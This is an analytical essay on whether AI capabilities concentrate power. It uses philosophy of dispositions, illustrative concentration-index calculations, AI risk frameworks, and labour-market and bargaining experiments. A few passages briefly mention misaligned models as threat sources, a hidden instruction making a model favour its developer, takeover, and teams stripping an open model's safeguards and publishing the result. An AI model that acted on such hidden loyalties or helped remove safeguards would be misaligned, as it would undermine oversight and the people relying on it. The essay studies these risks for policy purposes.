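Although Orwell uses the word "inherently", his explanation depends on access. A battleship strengthens a government against its subjects because the subjects can't build one. If mutineers capture it, the guns work just as well for them. A weapon helps whoever controls it, and its cost affects who that is likely to be. The technology therefore affects how power is distributed, even though it doesn't inherently favour tyrants. This effect is also less permanent than "inherently" suggests, since costs depend on the surrounding industry and can fall. People who point to the cost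 of training large AI models are making a similar argument.

### Whether the values are in the tool

The opposite view is the neutrality thesis, often expressed in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do". Philosophers rarely defend it at length, though Heyndels notes that Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) is the clear exception. Pitt argues that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. His critic Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two premises: if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts, and we can't identify them that way.

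Pitt asks his opponents to look at a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and point to the value in it. They can point to the bridge's height, but the drawing gives many other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as racist. He adds that different people see different values in the same object. A football stadium may represent prestige to a university's president and a future career to a player. A design can also fail to promote the value that supposedly went into it. If bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower buses, black passengers would still have reached the beach.

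Pitt allows that technology contains values in one sense. Engineers have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and the decision reflects how they weigh safety against cost. But he thinks this is trivial, because all human decisions reflect values in the same way.

This dispute is partly about the word "value". Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. An object can't endorse anything, so this definition nearly settles whether objects can have values. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can have one.

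Miller also proposes a test, under which an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, the function needs certain physical features, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. He discusses Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps. Unlike ordinary crematoria, these furnaces had extra chambers for speed and did not keep different people's ashes apart. It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for combining these features.

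Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects last. Voters can change a policy, but they can't easily make the New York subway accessible to disabled people, because that would mean digging up much of it. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the American nuclear arsenal. A decision built into a system like that can outlive everyone who made it. Miller's other main example, that the low bridges still restrict black New Yorkers, is weaker. He accepts Winner's account of the bridges only for the sake of argument, and Joerges's evidence suggests that they restricted very little.

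Miller's test works well for objects with one purpose but helps much less with general skills. A model's ability to find software flaws doesn't pass the test, because wanting to repair the flaws is an obvious innocent justification for it. Miller presents the test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove the skill neutral. A hidden instruction that made a model favour its developer in every dispute would be a better candidate, but it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

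A tool can affect the distribution of power whether or not it contains values. A landslide that blocks a road cuts off the village behind it, although the rocks contain nobody's values. Pitt could be right that a bridge contains no values, but a low bridge would still stop a tall bus. His claim that machines don't make anyone do anything is less convincing because, as Miller points out, a wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it.

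In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg contrasts the gun slogan with the idea that technologies affect a whole way of life. He observes that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. That is surely true, but he is comparing two levels of access to the same technology, so the example supports the importance of access at least as well as the importance of guns.

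### Tendencies that show only under certain conditions

Winner's ship, Orwell's musket and the low bridges each have a property that helps produce an effect, but only in some circumstances. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. The standard example is fragility. To call a glass fragile is to say, roughly, that it would break if someone dropped or struck it. The glass is fragile even if it never breaks.

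The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "capability" and "power" among the many words writers have used for dispositions. That fits how people talk about AI. A model that can find software flaws has that ability even when nobody is using it.

A disposition is *intrinsic* if it depends only on what the object is like. For example, an exact duplicate of a fragile glass would also be fragile, wherever we put it. A disposition is *extrinsic* if it depends partly on things outside the object, so one of two exact duplicates could have it while the other lacks it.

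Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on things outside the object that has them. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself has not changed. The power therefore depended on the lock, but it still belonged to the key, since most other pieces of metal would not have opened the door.

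Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disagrees and holds that all dispositions are intrinsic, a position he also attributes to Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis. One of his objections is that McKitrick's definition conflicts with the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if it were the only thing in the world. Someone on Park's side could say that the key's real disposition is to turn any lock of a certain shape, and that it keeps this disposition even though the door no longer has such a lock after the locksmith's visit.

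David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, follows C. B. Martin in pointing out that two things can have paired dispositions and produce a result together. On this view, the key is disposed to turn the lock and the lock is disposed to turn for the key. The two sides of this dispute disagree about whether the lock belongs in the description of the key's power or in a separate fact about the door. That matters less here than in metaphysics, because both sides need to mention the lock to explain why the door opens.

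The low bridges illustrate the distinction. A bridge nine feet high is disposed to stop anything taller, and this depends on the bridge alone. Its disposition to keep people without cars away from a beach also depends on how tall the buses are, whether the law allows them on the road, and whether there is another route. If these conditions changed, the bridge could lose that second disposition without any change to its structure.

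### What the label would have to say

If "power-concentrating" is a disposition, it must be extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the tool. Suppose an agency secretly holds one copy of a model that finds software flaws, while software maintainers share an identical copy. The two copies could shift power in opposite directions, and because they are identical, that difference must come from outside them. The model's skill still matters, since an agency with a secret spelling checker would be very little to worry about.

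More exactly, a capability is power-concentrating *under given conditions* if adding it to those conditions would give a few actors a larger share of the decisions they can impose on others. The comparison has to be with the same conditions without the capability, because otherwise we would blame the capability for concentration that was already there.

Whether AI favours concentrated power depends at least on who has access to it, how models behave, how they are overseen and deployed, and what rivals can do. It may also depend on the people AI is used on, as the different responses to Nazi broadcasts suggest.

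People can leave out conditions that everyone already knows. They can call a glass fragile without adding that it breaks when it falls on a hard floor at room temperature, because nearly all glasses are used in those conditions. There are no such standard conditions for calling a technology "power-concentrating". If people leave the conditions out, they may seem to disagree about the technology when they actually disagree about who will get it.

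Applied to power in society at large, Winner's strong claim would be that a technology concentrates power under all the conditions in which it works, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak claim would be that it does so under more of the conditions we are likely to meet, or to a greater degree, than some alternative does. Under Orwell's rule, a weapon's price affects which conditions are likely, because an expensive weapon tends to end up with a government.

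A capability could favour concentrated power by its nature to a high degree if it concentrated power under most realistic arrangements, and to a low degree if it did so only under a rare one. Fragility also comes in degrees. A steel beam breaks under enough force, but we call glass fragile because it breaks easily in a wide range of ordinary accidents. Treating the label as a matter of degree addresses the objection that anything concentrates power under sufficiently strange conditions, as even a spoon would if it were the only tool that could open the royal treasury. This is probably the most defensible meaning of "by its nature", and it makes the question partly one of forecasting.

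Starting to use the tool can also change the conditions. Lewis called a disposition "finkish" if an object gains or loses it at the moment when it would show. Suppose a regulator forces a company to share its model with competitors as soon as the company begins to pull ahead. The model might concentrate power if the company kept it to itself for long enough, but the regulator prevents that. Anyone who says that a model favours concentrated power when access is exclusive should therefore say how long the exclusivity has to last. Even if power stayed dispersed under such a regulator, we would learn little about what the model could do if the regulator lost its authority.

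## How capability and access combine, with worked numbers

To compare how concentrated power is with a capability and without it, we need a way to measure concentration. Competition authorities in the United States have a similar problem when two firms want to merge, and they use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. The same sum can be used for power. Give each actor a weight for how far it can get its way against the others, and divide each weight by the total to get the actor's share, *s*. The concentration index is then:

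C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one actor has all the power and 1/n if n actors have equal shares. Squaring the shares makes large ones count for more. One share of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the index, while four shares of 0.1 add 0.04 in total.

Suppose one large actor has weight 4 and six small actors have weight 1 each. The total is 10, so the large actor's share is 0.4 and each small actor's is 0.1. The index is 0.16 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.22, about what four or five equal actors would give. The large actor could be an intelligence agency and the small ones groups of software maintainers, but the weights and all results based on them are purely illustrative.

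### Two capabilities under three access regimes

An access regime describes who holds a capability. In this example, the holders are either the large actor alone, all seven actors, or only the six small ones.

Capability one doubles the weight of any actor that has it. If only the large actor has it, that actor's weight rises from 4 to 8 and the total from 10 to 14, so the index rises from 0.22 to (64 + 6)/196 = 0.357. If everyone has it, all the weights double but the shares don't change, so the index stays at 0.22. If only the small actors have it, their weights rise from 1 to 2 each while the large actor's stays at 4, so the index falls to (16 + 24)/256 = 0.156.

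Capability two raises its holder's weight to the power 1.5. It represents tools that benefit large actors more than small ones, such as a model that gives better results to users who can add more of their own computing power or data. The large actor's weight rises from 4 to 8 (4^1.5), while a small actor's stays at 1.

| Who holds the capability | Index with capability one | Index with capability two |
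|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Only the large actor | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| All seven actors | 0.22 | 0.357 |
| Only the six small actors | 0.156 | 0.22 |

While only the large actor has access, the two capabilities have the same effect, so we could not tell them apart however much evidence we gathered. Giving everyone else access reverses all of the concentration caused by capability one but none of that caused by capability two.

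Some of this depends on my-or-anyone's choice of units, which is a reason not to read much into the decimals.

 

If the small actors started with weight 2 and the large one with weight 8, the starting shares would be the same, but giving capability two to the small actors alone would lower the index to 0.18. The result for equal access does not depend on the units, because raising a fourfold lead to the power 1.5 always gives an eightfold lead.

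### Why the rise has no unique division

When only the large actor has capability one, the index rises by 0.137 from its starting value of 0.22. This rise requires both the capability and exclusive access to it, since the index returns to 0.22 if we either remove the capability or give it to everyone. We therefore can't divide the rise between the two factors by crediting each with the amount that disappears without it. Each would get the full 0.137, and the total would be 0.274, twice the actual rise.

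Adding capability and restricted access one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes, because the result depends on the order. An exclusive licence to a model that doesn't exist yet changes nothing, so if the licence comes first, the whole effect is attributed to the model when it arrives. If everyone has the model first, nobody's share changes until the others are shut out, and the whole effect is attributed to that decision.

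Biologists have argued about the same problem with genes and environments. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them. Capability and access combine in this second way, so nobody can say what fraction of the votes that radio won for the Nazis in March 1933 came from the transmitters and what fraction from Hitler's control of them.

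The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) explains when an effect can be divided between its causes. If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, the accelerations that each would produce alone add up to the actual acceleration. But neither a capability of one nor exclusive access raises the index by itself, so there are no separate contributions to add.

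Looking at many cases instead of one might help. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment with a trait in a single organism, but points out that one of them may still account for more of the variation in a population. Biologists usually measure this with analysis of variance, which splits the variation in an outcome among the factors that vary. Northcott thinks the method is badly suited to the purpose and proposes an alternative.

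One difficulty is that the share of variation in concentration attributed to capability depends on how common capability and exclusive access are, even if the capability works the same way everywhere. Consider a population of societies like the one in the example, where some have the capability and some don't, and where the large actor in some has exclusive access to whatever capability exists. If each condition holds independently in half of the societies, the analysis attributes a third of the variation to capability, a third to access and a third to their interaction. If half still have the capability but 90% have exclusive access, capability accounts for 82% of the variation and access for 9%. If instead 90% have the capability and half have exclusive access, capability accounts for 9% and access for 82%.

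Lewontin made this complaint about studies that inferred causes from the heritability of traits such as IQ. According to *Diversity and its causes*, he wrote that the division of variation depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". Similarly, the claim that access explains most of AI's effect on power may be true when many actors have similar models on different terms and false when a few companies have more capable models than the rest, even if AI works the same way in both periods.

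Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors. Finding that a crop does better in one location does not show whether the soil or the rain was responsible. Similarly, even a perfect estimate of the effect of exclusive access would not show whether that effect came from the price, the usage limits or the months of delay before others got the model.

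### The equal split as a convention

The Shapley value is a well-known rule that always produces a division. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out a coalition's winnings. It averages the amount each factor adds across every order in which the factors could arrive. For capability one in the large actor's hands, the capability adds 0 if it arrives first and 0.137 if it arrives second, and the same is true of exclusive access. Each therefore gets half the rise, about 0.069.

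The rule is attractive because the credits always add up to the total and interchangeable factors get equal credit. But we chose that second requirement, so the equal split it produces is not a discovery about AI. The split also doesn't predict the effect of an intervention. A regulator who read that half of the rise was due to access might expect equal access to lower the index by 0.069, when it would lower it by 0.137.

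The split also depends on what we compare exclusive access with. So far the alternative has been that everyone has the capability. If the alternative is that only the small actors have it, the capability contributes −0.064 when it is added first and 0.137 when it is added second. The average is 0.037, which leaves 0.100 for access. The capability's share falls from a half to about a quarter, even though the situation we are explaining is the same. With capability two and equal access as the alternative, the rule attributes the whole effect to the capability.

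Questions about particular changes don't have this problem. We can say what the index would be if nobody had capability one, if everyone had it, or if only the small actors did. Funders and regulators can also act on the answers to these questions, so we lose little by giving up the percentages.

### Four readings of "power-concentrating"

The label can still be useful if people say which comparison they have in mind. There are at least four possibilities.

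On the *every-regime reading*, a capability is power-concentrating if it raises the index no matter who holds it. This reading is the strong form of Winner's claim, applied to power in society at large. Neither capability in the example qualifies, because capability one lowers the index when only the small actors have it, and capability two leaves it unchanged.

It corresponds to the extreme case of what the philosopher James Woodward calls stability. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), he describes a causal relation as more stable the wider the range of background circumstances in which it holds. Capability two's tendency to concentrate power is therefore more stable than capability one's, since it holds in two of the three regimes rather than one. Woodward's idea also suggests why the label "concentrates power" causes so much trouble. Capability one doubles its holder's weight in all three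 regimes but concentrates power in only one, so its effect on its holder's weight is more stable than its effect on the concentration of power.

On the *equal-access reading*, a capability is power-concentrating if it raises the index when everyone has it on the same terms. Capability one scores 0 and capability two scores +0.137. Of the four readings, this one best isolates what better access rules could not fix, and it needs no forecast. Its disadvantage is that equal access may never happen. Capability one's score of 0 is not reassuring if one agency is going to keep it to itself.

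The *average reading* takes the likely regimes into account. We multiply the change in the index under each regime by that regime's probability and add up the results. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that only the large actor will hold the capability, 0.4 that everyone will, and 0.1 that only the small actors will:

- Capability one: 0.5 × 0.137 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.064) = +0.062
- Capability two: 0.5 × 0.137 + 0.4 × 0.137 + 0.1 × 0 = +0.123

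On these assumptions, both capabilities are power-concentrating, and capability two is about twice as bad. This reading seems the most useful for a funder who has to decide before anyone knows who will hold the result, but it depends heavily on the probabilities. If we swap the 0.5 and the 0.1, capability one's average falls to −0.018, so it no longer counts as power-concentrating even though the capability itself is the same. Capability two still scores +0.069. Capability one's average is negative whenever the small actors are more than about 2.2 times as likely as the large one to have exclusive access.

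Choosing the probabilities is the same problem that Lewontin raised about populations. According to *Diversity and its causes*, the right distribution of genotypes and environments could be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. Treating the three regimes as equally likely would give averages of +0.024 and +0.091, but not knowing their probabilities is a poor reason to assume they are equal. A forecast based on who has obtained similar capabilities in the past is probably better, though a capability's cost and other features complicate the forecast by affecting who gets it.

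An average can also hide the outcomes that matter most. Capability one raises the index by 0.062 on average, but the actual change is always an increase of 0.137, no change or a decrease of 0.064. Someone mainly worried about an irreversible takeover may give the 0.137 increase much more weight than it gets in the average.

On the *marginal reading*, a capability is power-concentrating if its next improvement would raise the index when it goes only to those who hold the capability today. If only the large actor has capability one, a second doubling raises that actor's weight to 16 and the index from 0.357 to 0.541. If everyone has it, a second doubling leaves the index unchanged. If only the small actors have it, a second doubling makes their weights equal to the large actor's and lowers the index to 0.143, the lowest possible value for seven actors.

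Some developers already use a test of this kind for other risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's requirement that a harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not already cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. By this test, a new flaw-finding model would add little to the agency's power if the agency already had equally good tools.

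The marginal reading suits a decision about a particular release because it starts from facts about who holds what. Its weakness is that small steps add up. If the large actor reached its doubled weight in ten equal percentage steps, the first step would raise the index by only about 0.010, and a regulator might reasonably approve it. Ten such approvals would raise the index by the full 0.137. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the risks of successive model releases and recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

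### Risk frameworks that separate the factors

Many AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will manage serious risks, focus mostly on what the models can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they give less systematic attention to the context in which people deploy the models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour.

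The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have developed a framework that separates a risk into *enabling capability* (what the system can do), *threat source* (who or what might cause the harm) and *deployment environment* (the conditions in which the system operates). Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to cyberattacks. Its threat sources range from attackers who want to automate cheap attacks to state-sponsored groups. Its environments include anonymous criminal servers, a botnet across many countries, and a secret state operation with a stock of unreported software flaws.

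These categories overlap with capability, access, oversight and model behaviour but don't match them exactly. The deployment environment includes any available oversight. The threat source can be a malicious user, which is partly a question of access, or a misaligned model, which is a question of model behaviour.

These factors are easier to separate on paper than to vary in an experiment. In one set of tests, the laboratory gave models security puzzles in an isolated computing environment with standard hacking tools and internet access, and assumed that the user was a moderately knowledgeable attacker. Only the model changed between tests, so differences in the results reflect capability. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can't show how much the environment or the attacker's knowledge matters.

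The lab's 2025 conclusion that none of the 18 models it evaluated had crossed its early-warning line for cyber offence similarly applied only to those models in those scenarios. In the next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote that the mix of proprietary and open-weight models had fundamentally changed the threat model. They cited data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, where open models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025.

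Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, have adapted the scheme for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They add a fourth factor, *societal resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three factors together exceed that capacity. They recommend judging all four factors together rather than separately, which is right if the factors interact. A release with the same capability can therefore cross the threshold in one society but not in another.

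They also describe how one actor's access can change everyone else's. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a large model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone. The worked example treats regimes as fixed, but one holder's actions can change a real regime.

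The biggest difference from the worked example is the direction of the effect. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a *lower* level of capability than a proprietary one, because more people can modify and misuse it. But wider access often reduces the concentration of power. Extending capability one from the large actor to everyone lowers the index from 0.357 to 0.22. Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness and suggest weighing such benefits against the added risk, but their four factors measure only the harm. Someone who used their thresholds to sort capabilities by their effect on power could easily restrict the ones that ought to spread.

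### What a single index misses

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a much more detailed measure of how AI changes the distribution of power. They treat power as a relation between two actors and doubt that one number could describe an actor's power over everyone else. For each pair, they would record six things: the resources the first actor can draw on, how it uses them, which of the second actor's actions it can affect, how much it changes their likelihood, what the first actor gives up to exert the influence, and what the second gives up by complying.

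This would capture differences that the concentration index leaves out. An agency's ability to break into computers and the maintainers' ability to repair flaws are different kinds of power, but in the worked example both are weights on the same scale.

Kim and colleagues have only proposed their measure and have not yet calculated any values. They want to settle its contents through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews with experts from universities, civil society, technology companies and governments. Their preliminary view is that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and the other three groups, with the technology sector gaining. One trend they cite for this is the wide availability of highly capable models. If they are right, wide availability has not so far stopped the companies from gaining, a pattern closer to capability two than capability one. They do not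 think the ideal disparity is zero, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to make regulations.

A detailed profile doesn't always show whether power has become more concentrated overall. If a new model gives companies more influence over universities but governments more influence over companies, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two changes. The designer of a single index makes that decision in advance by choosing the weights, and the resulting number doesn't show it.

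The concentration index also leaves out who the actors are. If the large actor and one of the small ones swapped places, the index would still be 0.22, even if the first was an elected government and the second a criminal gang. Adding a million people with no power to the seven actors wouldn't change the index either, because the square of zero is zero. The index also doesn't reflect whether a court can overrule the large actor, unless someone has already adjusted the weights for that.

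The ability to impose decisions can change suddenly even when the index rises smoothly. Suppose the seven actors settle disputes by majority, with votes in proportion to their weights. At the start, the large actor has 40% of the votes, and the six small ones can outvote it if they stick together. Once it is the only actor with capability one, it has 57% and wins every vote, even if all the others oppose it. The index is then 0.357. Two equal actors would have a much higher index, 0.5, yet neither could outvote the other.

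## Effects that remain when everyone has equal access

Some AI capabilities could concentrate power even if everyone has equal access to them. For example, giving a conscript the same AI systems as the general staff does not change his rank, and the general staff may no longer need him.

### The bargaining power of people who are needed

Rulers need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and employers need people to work, so both have to offer something in return. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments responsive. It cites Charles Tilly, who saw states' reliance on their citizens as a key reason political institutions became more inclusive. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

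Soldiers and police also restrain the government they serve, and even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security forces. Any of them can refuse an order, and if the government badly mistreats the communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Officials restrain it too, by using their own judgement when they apply a law. If machines did this work, these restraints would weaken, especially if the machines were loyal to one leader.

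The economic version of the argument starts from wages. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People influence what the economy produces largely by spending what they earn, and they can also strike or refuse to work for a company they dislike. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine point out that Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry because engineers were hard to replace and could leave for a competitor. If AI could do the engineers' jobs, the companies would no longer have that reason to please them.

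Equal access does not prevent any of this, because employers and rulers get AI too. Workers could use AI to start businesses or organise politically, which may help them a lot. But their bargaining power as workers came from their employers needing them, and having AI themselves doesn't make employers need them again.

In the worked example, one large actor had weight 4 and six small actors had weight 1 each, which gave a concentration index of 0.22. Suppose half of each small actor's weight comes from the large actor's need for its labour. If AI fully replaces that labour, each small actor's weight falls to 0.5 while the large actor's stays at 4, and the index rises to (16 + 6 × 0.25)/49 = 0.357. This is the same as when only the large actor had capability one, because halving everyone else's weight has the same effect on the shares as doubling the large actor's.

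Partial replacement has a smaller effect. If AI replaces half of the labour that the large actor needed, the index rises to 0.268, and the small actors together can still outvote the large one. They can no longer do so once AI has replaced more than two-thirds of that labour.

To bring the index back to 0.22 after full replacement, each small actor has to gain 0.5 in weight from its own use of AI. If the large actor gains too, each small actor needs an additional quarter of that gain, because it started with a quarter of the large actor's weight. For example, if AI doubles the large actor's weight from 4 to 8, each small actor has to gain 1.5, which quadruples its remaining weight from 0.5 to 2. If AI only doubles everyone's remaining weight, the index stays at 0.357.

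The half is an assumption, because nobody has measured what share of people's power comes from being needed. The example also assumes that the small actors will still need the large one as much as before, which may be wrong. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, could do much to reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. Large banks and law firms would also lose power if people could do without them.

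Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly that humans as a whole will lose influence to AI systems, which would not in itself concentrate power. But ordinary people stop being needed in that scenario, as they do in scenarios where AI concentrates power, and while a few humans still direct the AI systems, those few gain power relative to everyone else.

### What oil states suggest about votes and ownership

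Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. Rentier states get much of their income from a natural resource, usually oil, and many treat their citizens badly. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" in states that depend on taxes on AI companies, and they suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

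Oil states vary a lot, however. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each was ruled by one autocrat throughout the period studied. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared losing power, and Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt.

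A government may look after people whose work it doesn't need if it is afraid of them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless. A government's generosity also isn't evidence that power has stayed spread out. Omanis became much healthier under a sultan who still made the decisions.

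Norway better supports the view that votes and law can replace labour as a source of people's power. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country has remained a democracy. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable and fairly honest civil service, before it found oil. This fits a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

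This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries and armed forces. If its government tried to cancel an election, it would need many of them to cooperate.

Ownership might give people a more direct replacement for wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could share in economic growth through capital, redistribution or a universal basic income even if labour's share of GDP fell towards zero. They call this relative disempowerment, since people could be rich and still have a shrinking influence over what the economy does. Shareholders at least have a claim that doesn't depend on an employer needing their labour. But that claim depends on courts and police to enforce it, and a government that needs nobody's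 labour would lose less by ignoring it.

Drago and Laine add that a state which taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind other states. That is possible, but states already compete for business while spending very different amounts on welfare, so competition may not stop a state from funding a basic income this way.

In the worked example, rules that gave each small actor another 0.5 in secure votes or dividends would fully offset the replacement of its labour, as long as the large actor gained nothing else. Such rules are much easier to pass while workers and soldiers can still exert pressure by withholding their labour. The reply that votes and ownership can preserve people's power is therefore a better argument for acting early than for expecting the problem to resolve itself.

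### How quickly replacement might come

If employers and governments adopted AI slowly, people would have more time to pass those rules. Forecasts of when AI could do all human work vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are fairly similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording and that neither date deserves much confidence.

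Labour-market evidence is mixed as well. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of the whole economy find relative stability. In the industries most exposed to AI, however, hiring for junior roles has declined while senior employment has held steady or grown. Most of this evidence predates agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, so it is a poor guide to their effects.

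*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of any claim that full replacement is certain, but it matters less for the claim that replacement would concentrate power if it happened. Power can also shift well before replacement is complete, as the partial case in the worked example shows.

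Other factors could speed up adoption. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay payroll contributions and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules for human workers, with few equivalents for AI. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which would make human workers less useful even before AI has those skills.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that a government with no use for educated workers would have no incentive to fund schools. But parents who can vote would still want them, so this reply is convincing only if people have already lost much of their political power.

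### The same terms with different resources

People who can use AI on equal terms still have unequal amounts of money, computing power, data and skilled staff. A company and a pensioner may both be allowed to run a thousand AI agents at the same price per agent, but only the company is likely to have a thousand tasks for them and the money to pay.

Sharp and colleagues observe that once a model's parameters are published and everyone has the model, its use is still limited by computing power, engineering capacity and expertise, all of which favour well-resourced actors. Users who access a model through a company's servers don't have to buy the hardware, but the company may control updates and limit how far they can adapt the model to their own data. An agent also needs connections to databases, payment systems and other software, whose owners can refuse access.

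If better models cost more, people who can pay will have better agents negotiating for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what this might do. In December 2025 the company set up a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. In two of the market's four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know which model they had and could not intervene once bargaining began.

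Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, which suggests the choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions.

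People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. The participants were all volunteers from one AI company, which sells both models and has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is better. But the models were assigned at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the price differences.

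Customers who don't notice they are losing have no reason to switch or complain, so competition may not close the gap. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions proposed remedies such as a guaranteed baseline service and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability, but it does not present the problem as easy to solve.

Large actors gain still more if there are increasing returns to scale, as with capability two in the worked example, where a fourfold lead became an eightfold one. According to Sharp and colleagues, this could happen if a dominant firm uses its data to build better agents, which attract more users and produce more data. They also cite research finding that running more agents can improve results on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. But very similar agents duplicate each other's work, and the gains may then diminish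 sharply, so a large budget does not guarantee increasing returns.

### Who has gained from the same assistant

Cheap expertise could help the weak more than the strong. An AI lawyer helps someone who has never had a good lawyer more than someone who could always afford one. If a capability added 1 to every weight in the worked example, the large actor would have 5 and each small one 2, and the index would fall from 0.22 to 0.170. Even after full labour replacement, the same gain would bring the index to 0.196, still below the original 0.22.

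An experiment in Argentina gives some support to this hope. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly selected group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. More educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, a gap about three-quarters smaller. The less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834.

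Participants then answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and less educated users did slightly better than less educated non-users. Among users, however, a gap of 0.200 standard deviations remained between the education groups, so the assistant had not made them equally skilled.

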